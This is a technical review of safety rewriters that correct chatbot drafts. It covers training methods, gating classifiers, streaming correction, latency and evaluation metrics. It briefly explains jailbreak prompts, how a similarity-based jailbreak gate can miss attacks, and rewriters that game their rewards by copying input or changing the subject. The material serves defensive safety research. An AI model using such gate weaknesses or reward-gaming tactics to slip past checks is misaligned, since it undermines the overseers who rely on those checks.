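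An upper bound can fall while the quantity below it stays the same, so Ji and colleagues go too far when they write that optimising the bound "ensures" that the model effectively learns the correction. This hardly matters in practice. A rewriter always has a draft to work from, so it makes sense to train it to predict the correction from the draft, whatever this does to the ordinary loss.

### Identity warm-up

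Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy answers, using the original answers from part of the training set as both input and target. They call the result an identity Aligner. They then continued training it on corrections. The idea comes from residual networks in image recognition, where each layer passes its input along and learns only what to add.

They tried warm-up sets of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the data and tested the results on two sets of mostly harmful questions, BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. They report that the warm-up improved the final model and that the benefit peaks when the proportion is "10k to 50k". However, the largest share they tested, 50% of 50,000 examples, is only 25,000, so they may have meant 10% to 50%. They also say that finding the right share is difficult and would take more training runs, so the results support using some warm-up but not any particular amount.

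The warm-up examples can include bad answers, so the model first learns to copy everything and only later learns the exceptions. In the main training data, good drafts with unchanged targets train it to recognize *when* to copy, so that it doesn't over-correct. BART probably needs a warm-up less than Aligner does, since it tends to copy its input even before fine-tuning.

### Training settings

| | Njeh and colleagues' BART | SafeConv rewriter | Aligner |
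|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | BART | BART-base | Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B and 13B |
| Input | Rejected reply | Prompt and unsafe reply | Instruction, prompt and draft |
| Learning rate | Not given | 0.000005 | 0.00002 |
| Batch size | Not given | 16 | 256 |
| Epochs | Not given | Up to 50 | 3 |

Zhang and colleagues checked the SafeConv rewriter on validation data after every epoch, kept the best version, and stopped training if three epochs passed without improvement. Ji and colleagues used the same settings for all three sizes of Aligner, with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens. Eight GPUs each processed four examples at a time and added up the gradients from eight rounds before every update, giving a batch size of 256. Three passes through 50,000 examples therefore take fewer than 600 updates, not counting the warm-up. This training run is short enough that a developer could repeat it whenever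 the safety rules change.

### Explaining before rewriting

*A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024), the DetoxLLM paper, kept likelihood training but changed the target. ChatGPT explained in up to three sentences why each toxic text was toxic, and the models learned to produce the explanation before the civil version. In principle, this helps a model identify the problem words before it starts to edit.

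Training the rewriter to write an explanation before its rewrite seems to help only larger models. Khondaker and colleagues multiplied the scores for non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency to get a joint score out of 100. On posts from a range of websites, explanations raised the joint score of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 from 50.5 with only an instruction to 54.8. But BART fell from 57.9 with plain fine-tuning to 32.7 with explanations, and T5 fell from 50.7 to 28.9. Both still removed about as much toxicity as they did without explanations, but their rewrites kept much less of the original meaning. A small model may struggle to learn two tasks at once, and any mistake in its explanation can carry over into the rewrite.

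On the ParaDetox test set, explanations changed the joint score by less than one point for all three models, compared with the same baselines. The harm to small models and the benefit to the larger one therefore depend on the data.

Khondaker and colleagues preferred the LLaMA model with explanations because it produced the least toxic text of the models they had trained on their own data, though plain BART had a higher joint score. Human raters gave one of the top two grades to 67.5% of LLaMA's rewrites and 65.6% of BART's. The evidence that explanations improve the rewrite is weak, though they may still be useful to users.

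### A corrector that collects its own pairs

All the methods so far need a finished set of pairs before training starts. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed how to train a rewriter without one, two years before Aligner. They also wrote the combined system as a sum over drafts, as Ji and colleagues later did.

Their method needs a generator, a separate corrector and an automatic score v, for example from a toxicity classifier. The generator writes several outputs for each prompt, and any two of them form a training pair if the second scores higher than the first. The chance of picking a particular pair (y, y′) for training is proportional to

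exp(α × [v(y′) − v(y)] + β × s(y, y′)),

where s measures how similar the two texts are. A larger α favours big improvements, and a larger β favours small edits. The corrector trains on these pairs with the usual likelihood loss. It then writes corrections of its own, which join the pool and can form new pairs.

Welleck and colleagues tested this on prompts that can lead a language model to produce toxic text. When GPT-2 alone wrote 25 continuations of a prompt, the chance that at least one was toxic was 52%. Up to three rounds of correction by a second GPT-2 reduced this to 2.6% and barely changed fluency. The same corrector, without retraining, reduced the figure for the much larger GPT-3 from 18% to 2.5%. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the same classifier scored both the training pairs and the final outputs.

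They also tested which parts of the method matter, though on arithmetic problems and a sentence-writing task instead of toxicity. Without the rule that the second text must score higher, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 78% to 62%. Choosing evenly among the improving pairs, instead of favouring large improvements and small edits, lowered accuracy by only one point. This suggests that a developer using a dataset like HH-RLHF should first check that each target is better than its input, and then consider how closely the two are related. But arithmetic is a poor guide to how much that relation matters, because a program can be correct even if it keeps little of the draft.

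### Reinforcement learning

Likelihood training rewards a model only for reproducing the target. It penalizes an equally good rewrite in different words, and it may penalize a wrong word that makes a reply dangerous no more than a harmless mistake. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by scoring rewrites the model generates itself.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, applied this to toxic sentences in two stages. They first fine-tuned a model on a fifth of the ParaDetox training pairs, leaving out those whose two sentences differed too much in meaning. They then used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs only the toxic sentences and no targets. For each sentence the model writes four rewrites, and each one gets the reward

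R = λ × (probability that the rewrite is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original),

where λ sets how much non-toxicity counts. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group and divides by its standard deviation. If the four rewards are 1.2, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, the average is 1.5 and the results are about −1.6, 0, 0.5 and 1.1. The model then becomes more likely to write the last two and less likely to write the first. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model keep the training stable.

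On the ParaDetox test set, Llama 3.1 8B trained in this way got a joint score of 69.6. The same model fine-tuned on all the pairs got 65.4, and BART got 66.4. The gain is modest, and part of it may come from the reward, which measures much the same things as the score. The dataset's human-written rewrites scored only 65.4, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a better rewrite. The gains were larger on two datasets the models had not trained on. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 40.6 to 51.9 on one and from 65.6 to 71.4 on the other, which is better evidence that reinforcement learning helps.

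The supervised stage was essential. Without it, Llama scored only 52.7, partly because it refused to rewrite 99 of the 671 test sentences. Using 30% or 40% of the pairs gave slightly lower scores than using 20%, so too much supervised training may also hurt. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model with more supervised training more often produces four rewrites of the same quality. All four then match the group average and give GRPO no training signal.

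### What the reward should measure

A reward that adds scores for several qualities can reinforce bad rewrites. With λ = 1 in Yu and colleagues' formula, a good rewrite might score 1 + 0.8 = 1.8. An exact copy of the insult would score about 0 + 1 = 1, and a pleasant remark about the weather might score 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. The good rewrite scores highest, but if the model never writes one, training reinforces the best of what it did write, which could be the remark about the weather.

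A rewriter can score well by copying its input or by changing the subject. *IntentionReasoner* (2025) used GRPO to train a model that rewrites users' queries instead of chatbots' answers. When the training examples were too hard, the model copied the query to gain reward. *AMEND* (2026) warns about the opposite case, in which a rewrite changes the subject and still gets an acceptable total score. It discards any rewrite that scores below 0.72 for similarity or 0.70 for fluency, then ranks the rest. AMEND uses this rule to choose between finished rewrites, but a developer could build the same minimums into a reward.

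A minimum similarity suits rude sentences but not dangerous answers because, as when filtering training pairs, it would discard good corrections that share little with the draft. Yu and colleagues' similarity term has a milder form of this drawback, since it rewards the model for keeping the dangerous content. They also report that their method handles implicit toxicity poorly, which they attribute mainly to a lack of such examples in the training data.

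The reward in Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues' *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) looks more suitable for a response rewriter, although they designed it for cleaning up pre-training text. Their rewriter, based on Llama 3.1 8B, receives a passage and its continuation and rewrites the continuation if necessary. If the continuation was already safe, the reward is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for anything else. If it was unsafe, the reward is the average of a safety score and a quality score from a judge model, regardless of similarity to the original.

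The rewriter is trained to copy safe text unchanged and to rewrite unsafe text freely. By the end of training, its output shared about 98% of its tokens with the original when the original was safe, and about 63% when it was unsafe.

The method depends on labelling safe texts correctly. If a harmless draft is labelled unsafe, the model gets no extra reward for leaving it alone and may learn to over-correct. Tan and colleagues reduced this risk by having a larger model judge each text eight times and keeping only the texts that got the same judgement every time. But this also removes the borderline cases, which are the most useful for training a rewriter to decide whether to change anything.

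## When does the rewriter step in?

A developer can run the rewriter on every draft, run it only on drafts flagged by a gate (a classifier or score), or have it correct each sentence while the upstream model is still writing. This choice affects which toxic drafts the rewriter can fix and whether users wait longer for answers that need no changes.

### Rewriting every draft

Ji and colleagues send every draft to their rewriter, Aligner, without a gate, and it either copies the draft or corrects it to some degree. Inside the model, they found a pattern of activity that was stronger when Aligner corrected a draft than when it copied one. The difference appeared mainly in the early layers, which suggests that these layers determine how much to change and the later ones make the changes. By strengthening or weakening the pattern, they could vary the output from outright copying to heavier correction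 than usual. A developer could perhaps use this as an adjustable setting, but Ji and colleagues tested it only as a way of understanding the model.

Without a gate to select which drafts go to the rewriter, it processes all of them, including every harmful one. But it might also spoil good drafts, and the only protection against this is training it to copy them unchanged.

### The LangKit gate

Njeh and colleagues send a draft to their BART rewriter only if it scores above a threshold for toxicity or for what they call jail-breaking. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, for example by asking it to play a car thief. The scores come from LangKit, WhyLabs's open-source toolkit for monitoring language models. For GPT-4, the thresholds are 0.58 for toxicity and 0.49 for jail-breaking.

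LangKit's toxicity score comes from a toxic-comment classifier and runs from 0 to 1. WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Modules* lists it as suitable for any text, so using it on drafts makes sense.

The jail-breaking score measures how closely a text resembles known attacks. WhyLabs' *Navigating Threats* (2023) describes a collection of 2,164 attack prompts and an embedding model, e, that turns each one into a vector. The score of a new text x is its highest cosine similarity to any attack a in the collection:

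score(x) = max cos(e(x), e(a)), taken over all attacks a.

In the examples from WhyLabs, "Tell me a joke" scores 0.26 and "Tell me how to steal a car" scores 0.79. A prompt that asks the model to pretend to be an evil AI and explain how to bake a cake scores 0.57, which is above the 0.49 threshold.

WhyLabs designed this score for users' prompts, but Njeh and colleagues apply it to the model's responses. The gate could therefore let through a draft that explains how to steal a car, because a list of tools and steps might not look much like an attack prompt. It could also send a refusal for correction because the refusal repeats the request ("I can't tell you how to steal a car") and so resembles an attack prompt. Even on prompts, WhyLabs expected the method to miss many attacks, because new attacks may not resemble old ones.

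Using the score on prompts, as intended, would have a different drawback. It would block many good answers, because modern chatbots already answer many risky prompts safely. Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) compared filters on prompts with filters on responses in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*. They had GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 answer 1,250 hand-written prompts, many of them about sex, hate, violence or self-harm, and blocked whatever Microsoft's commercial safety filter flagged. When the filter read only the prompts, 47.8% of users' turns ended with a safe and relevant answer, compared with 85.7% when it read only the responses. However, the prompt filter let fewer harmful answers through (1.3% of turns, compared with 2.4%).

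### Choosing a threshold

To set their thresholds, Njeh and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and looked for the one with the largest average reduction:

τ* = argmax over τ of [ Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ′) × 1(sᵢ > τ) ] / [ Σ 1(sᵢ > τ) ].

Here sᵢ is the score of draft i, sᵢ′ is the score of its rewrite, and 1(sᵢ > τ) is 1 if the draft's score is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The formula averages only over the drafts that BART rewrites.

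Suppose five drafts score 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the rewriter brings every draft it receives to 0.3.

| Threshold | Drafts rewritten | Average reduction | Total reduction | Total minus 0.25 per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.375 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 3 | 0.43 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

The formula gives a threshold of 0.8, which removes less than half as much toxicity as a threshold of 0.4 and leaves the draft scoring 0.7 untouched. In general, it gives high thresholds whenever the worst drafts improve the most, as they should with a working rewriter.

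Njeh and colleagues also limit the share of drafts that BART may correct, to 50% for example. This doesn't help, because the formula already corrects too few drafts and the limit only rules out correcting more. A better rule would maximise the total reduction minus a fixed penalty for each rewrite, as in the last column. With a penalty of 0.25, the best of the four thresholds is 0.55. The penalty represents the delay and the risk of spoiling an acceptable answer, and the developer has to choose its size.

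The published numbers also don't fit the gate that Njeh and colleagues describe. For Mistral, they report an average jail-breaking reduction of 0.34 among drafts above the 0.49 threshold, but the highest score they report for any Mistral draft is 0.46, so no draft should have triggered that part of the gate.

The toxicity scores also suggest that BART may have rewritten drafts below the threshold. Since Mistral's drafts average 0.42 and the threshold is 0.50, many drafts probably scored between 0.39 and 0.50 and should have passed through unchanged. Yet the highest score after correction is 0.39. If BART did rewrite drafts below the threshold, the results describe a rewriter with little or no gating. Njeh and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same data they used to test the system, so the thresholds may work less well on new prompts.

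### How the errors combine

Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, r the gate's recall (the share of harmful drafts it flags) and s the rewriter's success rate on those. The gate sends on a share hr of all drafts, and the rewriter fixes hrs of them. The remaining harm is

h − hrs = h(1 − rs).

Zhang and colleagues' gate is a classifier that reads the prompt and the reply together. Its recall on SafeConv's test set is 71.7%, so even a perfect rewriter would leave 28.3% of harmful replies unchanged. Their rewriter fixed about 64% of flagged replies, averaged over four chatbots, according to the same classifier. If 10% of drafts were harmful, about 5.4% would still be harmful after rewriting (10% × (1 − 0.717 × 0.64)). This estimate is rough because the recall was measured on people's Weibo posts and the success rate on chatbots' replies.

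A better classifier might not raise recall much on this data, because even a single human annotator found only 78.2% of the unsafe replies when measured against the combined labels of all three annotators. On the more strictly cleaned conversations, where the harm is subtler, the gate's recall was 59.3%.

Hu and colleagues give a clearer case, because people labelled both the drafts and the rewrites. Of the 1,250 drafts, 46 (3.68%) were harmful, and the filter flagged 16 of those, a recall of 35%. The system rewrote each flagged draft once, ran the filter again on the result, and blocked the rewrite if the filter flagged it too. None of the rewrites that reached the user was harmful, so s was effectively 1, and the formula gives 3.68% × (1 − 0.35), or 2.4%. That is 30 harmful answers, and a better rewriter could not have prevented any of them because the filter had missed them all.

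The share of flagged replies that are false alarms depends on how common unsafe replies are. About 78% of the replies that SafeConv's gate flags are unsafe, in a dataset where around 17% of all replies are unsafe. The figures imply that the gate flags about 4% of safe replies. If only 1% of a chatbot's drafts were harmful, the same gate would flag 0.7% of all drafts correctly and 4.1% wrongly, so about 85% of the drafts sent to the rewriter would be acceptable. Similarly, 104 of the 120 drafts that Hu and colleagues' filter flagged were not harmful. A rewriter behind a gate therefore needs to be able to copy acceptable drafts unchanged, as Aligner does.

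To include the damage to safe drafts, let f be the share of safe drafts that the gate flags and b the chance that a rewrite makes a safe draft harmful. The remaining harm becomes

h(1 − rs) + (1 − h)fb.

Rewriting everything means setting both r and f to 1. If h is 1% and s is 80%, this leaves less harm than using SafeConv's gate only if the rewriter makes fewer than about 1 in 400 safe drafts harmful. For a chatbot that is already quite safe, a gate that misses more than a quarter of the harm can still be better than rewriting everything.

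### Correcting while the draft is being written

Aligner and the gated systems all wait for a complete draft. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, applied the same idea to one sentence at a time:

1. The answer so far, p, starts empty.
2. The upstream model reads the question and p, and writes the next sentence.
3. The rewriter reads the question, p and the new sentence. It copies the sentence if it is fine and otherwise writes a better one.
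4. The system adds the rewriter's sentence to p.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the rewriter returns nothing or p reaches its maximum length. The final p is the answer.

Unlike in Aligner, the upstream model continues from the corrected text. Suppose a user wants revenge for being embarrassed, and the upstream model's second sentence suggests messing with the other person's things. If the rewriter replaces that with advice to talk to them, the third sentence will probably be about how to have the conversation. One correction can therefore prevent several later problems, while the larger upstream model still does most of the reasoning.

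The training is also like Aligner's, but each example contains a question, the answer so far, the original next sentence and a corrected one. Lou and colleagues had GPT-4 and two large open models write the corrections, and told them to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

The method has two practical limits. It needs an upstream model that can continue a partial answer after the rewriter has edited it, which not every commercial service allows. The rewriter also can't change a sentence once the user has seen it, even if the next sentence shows that the answer was becoming toxic.

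A gate can also work during generation. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained one called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful an answer is likely to become. For each partial answer in the training data, they generated 16 continuations, scored each for harm and used the average as the target. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but most continuations would, so it gets a high score.

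The 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard was tested on 813 unsafe answers. It flagged 92.6% of them by the end of the sentence where the harm began, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. It also flagged 4.5% of the safe answers in a test set designed to look unsafe. Its recall is far higher than that of Hu and colleagues' filter, but the test sets differ too much for a direct comparison.

StreamGuard only flags a problem, and the system still has to act on it. *CARE* (2025) holds the latest tokens in a buffer while a safety classifier checks them. If the classifier flags them as unsafe, the system deletes them and generates that part again with an added intervention, up to a set number of attempts. The user sees none of this. In *Sanitize Your Responses* (2025), the upstream model interrupts and repairs its own answer, and the user notices only a brief pause. The method in *Leveraging Importance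 Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) corrects individual tokens to minimize the delay before the first word.

Some evidence suggests that intervening early also gives better answers. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) compared a method that acts during generation with a single GPT-4o call that kept or rewrote each finished answer. The GPT-4o rewrites were safer than the original answers, but intervening during generation led to more accurate safety judgments and fewer refusals. GPT-4o was given instructions but wasn't trained for the task, so a trained rewriter might have done better.

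### Delay and cost

A whole-response rewriter can't start until the draft ends. If the upstream model writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token draft takes eight seconds, and the user sees nothing until then. A gate that reads whole drafts causes the same wait, even for answers it approves. Kavumba and colleagues point out that the alternative is to show the text as it arrives and risk users reading something harmful before the check finishes.

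Correcting one sentence at a time shortens the wait to roughly the time needed for one sentence. Lou and colleagues found that the first token took ten times as long to appear with Aligner as with Stream Aligner, about what one would expect for ten-sentence answers. Stream Aligner's time per token was also lower, at 0.80 times Aligner's.

A sentence-level gate can be even faster because it can check one sentence while the upstream model writes the next. *SentGuard* (2026) reports that this overlap keeps most of the checking time from adding delay. Stopping unsafe answers early also saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per answer, depending on the test set.

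The rewriting itself can take anything from under a second to half a minute. Hu and colleagues measured 11 versions of their system, all using general models with written instructions instead of a rewriter trained on pairs. Most versions first decided whether to refuse or rewrite and what the topic was:

| Who decides | Who rewrites | Average time per flagged draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers | Qwen3-4B | 0.47 seconds |
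| Separate calls to a language model | Qwen3-4B | 13.8 seconds |
| Small classifiers | GPT-5 | 17.7 seconds |
| Separate calls to a language model | GPT-5 | 28.1 seconds |

The slower versions were neither safer nor more useful, so there was little reason to accept the delay. These times don't include writing the original draft or running the two filter checks. A single check took one to two seconds on average, mostly because of the network, so in the fastest version the checks took longer than the rewrite.

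The fastest version added an average of only 0.045 seconds per turn, because the filter flagged fewer than one draft in ten. Real traffic would need even fewer rewrites. When Hu and colleagues replayed two days of real traffic, about 150,000 prompts, the response filter blocked about 1 in 875 turns. At that rate, the filter's overhead matters much more than the rewriter's.

Aligner has to run on every response. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter rewriter adds about a tenth to the computation needed to generate text with a 70-billion-parameter model, but doubles it for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ji and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation and suggest trying rewriters of 0.5 billion parameters.

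### Rewriting instead of blocking

A system that has flagged a draft can rewrite it, block it, or ask the upstream model to try again. Zhang and colleagues argue against repeated retries because some prompts make a chatbot produce unsafe replies almost every time. If 90% of the replies to a prompt are unsafe, five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and getting a safe reply takes ten attempts on average, so a single rewrite is faster if it works.

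In Hu and colleagues' test, rewriting flagged drafts instead of blocking them raised the share of turns with a safe and relevant answer from 85.7% to 95.0%. The same 30 harmful answers got through either way. With no filter, 94.0% of turns already had a safe and relevant answer. Most of the gain over blocking came from the 104 acceptable drafts that the filter had flagged by mistake, which blocking throws away and rewriting replaces with something usable. Because false alarms matter less with rewriting, a developer who rewrites can set a lower threshold for flagging than one who blocks, which would catch more of the harm that the filter missed.

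A second test used 5,654 public prompts, a different filter and automatic grading. As in the first test, rewriting let through the same number of harmful answers as blocking. It reduced the share of blocked turns from 4.1% to 0.5%. Neither test covers agents that take actions as well as write text. If an agent sends an email before the filter checks its response, rewriting the response won't recall the email.

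The clearest example of rewriting in a public product edits people's messages, not a chatbot's. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the gaming platform would rephrase profanity in its chat instead of replacing it with hash marks, so that "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Everyone in the chat is notified when the system changes a message, and users who swear repeatedly still face penalties. Nogueira dos Santos, Melnyk and Padhi had imagined something similar for social media in 2018.

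Roblox checks messages at several levels. Small specialised models check every message, and very large models, which are too slow to check everything in real time, handle only those the small models classify with low confidence. Roblox began by rephrasing only profanity, where deleting or replacing a word usually keeps the message intact, and it still uses other safety measures for more serious behaviour.

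## How can one tell whether a rewrite is safe, faithful and fluent?

Researchers usually score a rewrite's safety, content preservation and fluency with separate automatic measures. These measures can work for rude sentences, but some fail badly when the draft is a polite answer that could hurt someone.

### Safety

A toxicity classifier takes a text and returns a score from 0 to 1, usually the estimated probability that people would call the text toxic. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists Perspective API, a well-known online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, among the tools that provide such scores. Researchers can't repeat an old measurement with a hosted classifier once its operator changes or withdraws the model. Detoxify, the classifier used in *CausalDetox* (2026), is a publicly available alternative.

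These classifiers learn mainly from rude comments, so they may give a very low toxicity score to a polite answer that recommends a fatal dose. Average scores can also be misleading. Suppose two out of ten drafts score 0.9 and the other eight score 0.1. One rewriter lowers the eight harmless drafts to 0 and leaves both toxic ones unchanged. Another lowers one toxic draft to 0.1 and changes nothing else. Both reduce the average by 0.08, but only the second makes anything safer. The share of outputs above a fixed threshold would show the difference.

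To measure harm instead of rudeness, a developer can give people or a language model the whole conversation and a written definition of harm, then ask whether the reply is harmful by that definition. The judge needs the user's prompt for the same reason the rewriter does. The result still depends on the definition and the judge.

### Content preservation

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared word sequences. If pₙ is the share of the rewrite's n-word sequences that also occur in a comparison text, then

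BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼,

where b lowers the score of a rewrite that is too short. The comparison text should be a good rewrite by a person, called a reference, but many researchers have none and use the original instead.

Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between the vectors that a model such as LaBSE produces for the original text and its rewrite, so replacing a word with a synonym lowers the score only slightly.

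Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) point out in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* that neither measure distinguishes a change of tone from a change of content. The more a rewriter changes the style, the lower it scores, even if it keeps everything else. In one of their examples, the task is to make a headline about the presidents of China and Brazil having lunch sound more positive. In the faithful version, the two great presidents strengthen ties over lunch. In the unfaithful one, China's president enjoys lunches with the Brazilian first lady, which is wrong but repeats more of the original words.

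Pauli and colleagues built a test set of 500 samples along these lines and had three people rate each one. Many similarity measures showed no correlation with the ratings. The same measures had looked reasonable on older datasets, perhaps because rewrites in those datasets that succeeded in one way often succeeded in the others. In one set of simplified sentences, people's ratings of style and content correlated at 0.71, so a measure could match the content ratings just by tracking overall quality.

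Their own measure uses a language model to estimate how likely each token of the rewrite is under three instructions: rewrite the sentence in the new style, paraphrase it, or repeat it. The score is

C = (1/n) × Σ log max(pᵢ(restyle), pᵢ(paraphrase), pᵢ(repeat)),

averaged over the n tokens. A polite substitute for an insult is likely under the first instruction and a copied word under the third. "First lady" is unlikely under all three, so it lowers the score.

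### Fluency

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens)).

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.1, the text's perplexity is 10. Researchers treat lower perplexity as a sign of fluency, but a stock refusal can score well because it is so predictable, while a correct sentence containing a drug's rare name may score poorly. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) cites earlier work arguing that perplexity may not match people's judgements of fluency. *CausalDetox* therefore also uses a language model to rate each sentence as incoherent, awkward or fluent.

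According to *SynthDetoxM*, earlier English detoxification work usually measured fluency with acceptability classifiers trained on CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. These classifiers score one sentence at a time, so they can accept a reply that is grammatical but doesn't follow from the question.

A single language model can also score all three qualities. In *Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), the prompt contains the text and a question, such as how natural the text is on a scale from 1 to 5. This is convenient, but the model's scores still need to be checked against human ratings.

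### The joint score

Detoxification researchers often multiply the three scores for each rewrite and average the products:

J = (1/n) × Σ S(yᵢ) × C(xᵢ, yᵢ) × F(yᵢ),

where xᵢ is the original, yᵢ the rewrite, and S, C and F are safety, content preservation and fluency, each between 0 and 1. Multiplying means that a rewrite with a zero on any measure gets zero overall.

Take two drafts. A user asks why their file has disappeared, and the first draft answers, "Because you restarted before saving, you moron." Another user asks how many paracetamol tablets to take for a headache, and the second draft answers, "Take twelve tablets with a glass of water." The light edit drops "you moron" from the first and changes "twelve" to "two" in the second. With invented but plausible scores, and a toxicity classifier as the safety measure, the results might be:

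| Draft | Output | Safety | Similarity | Fluency | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | Verbatim copy | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Rude | Bare refusal | 0.99 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Rude | Light edit | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Dangerous | Verbatim copy | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Dangerous | Bare refusal | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Dangerous | Light edit | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

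For the rude draft, the joint score gives the right order. For the dangerous one, it puts the overdose first.

The formula also lets a doubling of either safety or similarity make up for a halving of the other. In *nikita.sushko at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (Voronin, Moskovsky and Sushko, 2025), adding two training objectives to a Russian rewriter raised its safety score from 0.589 to 0.929 but lowered similarity from 0.810 to 0.722. The product of the two rose from 0.45 to 0.66, but a user who cares a great deal about the lost content might not consider this an improvement.

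The order of calculation also matters, and J multiplies each rewrite's scores before averaging across rewrites. If one rewrite is safe but unrelated to its draft and another is faithful but toxic, each has a product of 0, so J is 0. Averaging first would give 0.5 for safety and 0.5 for similarity, with a product of 0.25, although neither rewrite is usable.

### When the content is the problem

Replacing the toxicity classifier with a good judge of harm would correct the worst mistake in the table, because the copied overdose would get safety and joint scores near 0. But the similarity term would still reward closeness to the draft, whether or not the edit made the advice safe. Changing "twelve" to either "two" or "a dozen" is a tiny edit that keeps similarity high, although only "two" makes the advice safe. A fuller reply that also included the daily limit and advice to get medical help for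 anyone who had already taken more would score lower than the one-word fix, because it would share less with the draft. A test of whether the rewrite paraphrases the draft, such as the one Njeh and colleagues applied to their BART rewriter, has the same problem.

When the draft's message is harmful, high content preservation is a failure. The rewrite should address the user's legitimate need, which here is relief from a headache, and keep whatever in the draft is true and safe to pass on, such as taking the tablets with water. It should also fit the conversation, including anything the user has mentioned about their age, their health or their reason for asking.

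One can try to measure this by judging which of two answers to a question is more helpful to the user. For the headache question, an answer giving a safe dose would normally be judged more helpful than a bare refusal. But judging helpfulness alone can favour dangerous detail, as in the PKU-SafeRLHF example where the answer that began to explain poisons was judged more helpful, so harm needs to be judged separately.

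Ji and colleagues scored Aligner's rewrites separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the results sometimes went in opposite directions. When the 7-billion-parameter Aligner corrected Llama2-7B-Chat's answers to HarmfulQA, harmlessness improved by 22.1% on their measure while helpfulness fell by 5.7%. A single score for overall quality would have hidden this difference. Some of GPT-4's refusals scored low on both measures, so refusing does not guarantee a good harmlessness score. Aligner improved these refusals by adding information.

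A developer could combine the two verdicts by discarding unsafe rewrites and then comparing the rest on helpfulness. Hu and colleagues used a similar measure, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant, to compare blocking with rewriting.

### Net win rate

Comparisons between a draft and its rewrite produce wins, losses and ties. The net win rate is

(wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties).

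If the rewrite wins 350 of 700 comparisons, loses 150 and ties 200, the net win rate is (350 − 150) / 700, or +28.6%. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

This does not mean that harmful outputs fell by 28.6%. Suppose 70 of the 700 drafts were harmful. The 350 wins could all come from slightly kinder wording in drafts that were already safe, leaving all 70 harmful answers in place, or they could include repairs of all 70. The number of harmful answers could also rise if some of the 150 losses were safe drafts that the rewriter made dangerous. A win also counts the same whether the rewrite removed a mild insult or instructions for making a bomb.

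Two rewriters with the same net win rate can behave differently. One with 200 wins, no losses and 500 ties also gets +28.6%, but it never made an answer worse, while the first rewriter did so 150 times. A reported net win rate should therefore come with the numbers of wins, losses and ties.

To measure how much rewriting reduces harm, someone has to label each draft and each rewrite as harmful or not. If 70 of 700 drafts are harmful but only 20 of the rewrites are, the share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 2.9%, a relative reduction of 71%.

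Ji and colleagues describe Aligner's results as percentage increases in helpfulness and harmlessness, but these are best read as net win rates because they come from comparing corrected answers with the originals. On BeaverTails, their smallest Aligner scores 28.6% for harmlessness when correcting GPT-4's answers. This means the judge preferred the corrected answers more often than the originals, but it doesn't show how many of GPT-4's original answers were harmful.

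### Do automatic scores agree with people?

The best evidence comes from TextDetox, a competition in which teams rewrite the same toxic sentences. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which covered nine languages. For the automatic score, a classifier measured safety, and LaBSE measured similarity to the original. The fluency score was ChrF, which counts the character sequences a rewrite shares with a human reference.

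Crowdworkers then judged 100 sentences per language. They saw the original and the rewrite in random order and picked the more offensive one. They also judged whether the two meant the same thing and rated the fluency of each. The final ranking used their judgments.

The team SmurfCat had the best automatic score but came second in the human evaluation, behind SomethingAwful, which ranked sixth automatically. Among the 18 systems that people scored in all nine languages, including three baselines, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.89 between the automatic and human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That is good agreement, but it is probably due in large part to systems that failed in some languages and so did badly on both rankings. For English alone, the scores of 20 systems give a rank correlation of only about 0.15.

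| System (English) | Method | Automatic joint score | Human joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmurfCat | Fine-tuned mT0-XL | 0.602 | 0.832 |
| nikita.sushko | Fine-tuned mT0-XL | 0.553 | 0.702 |
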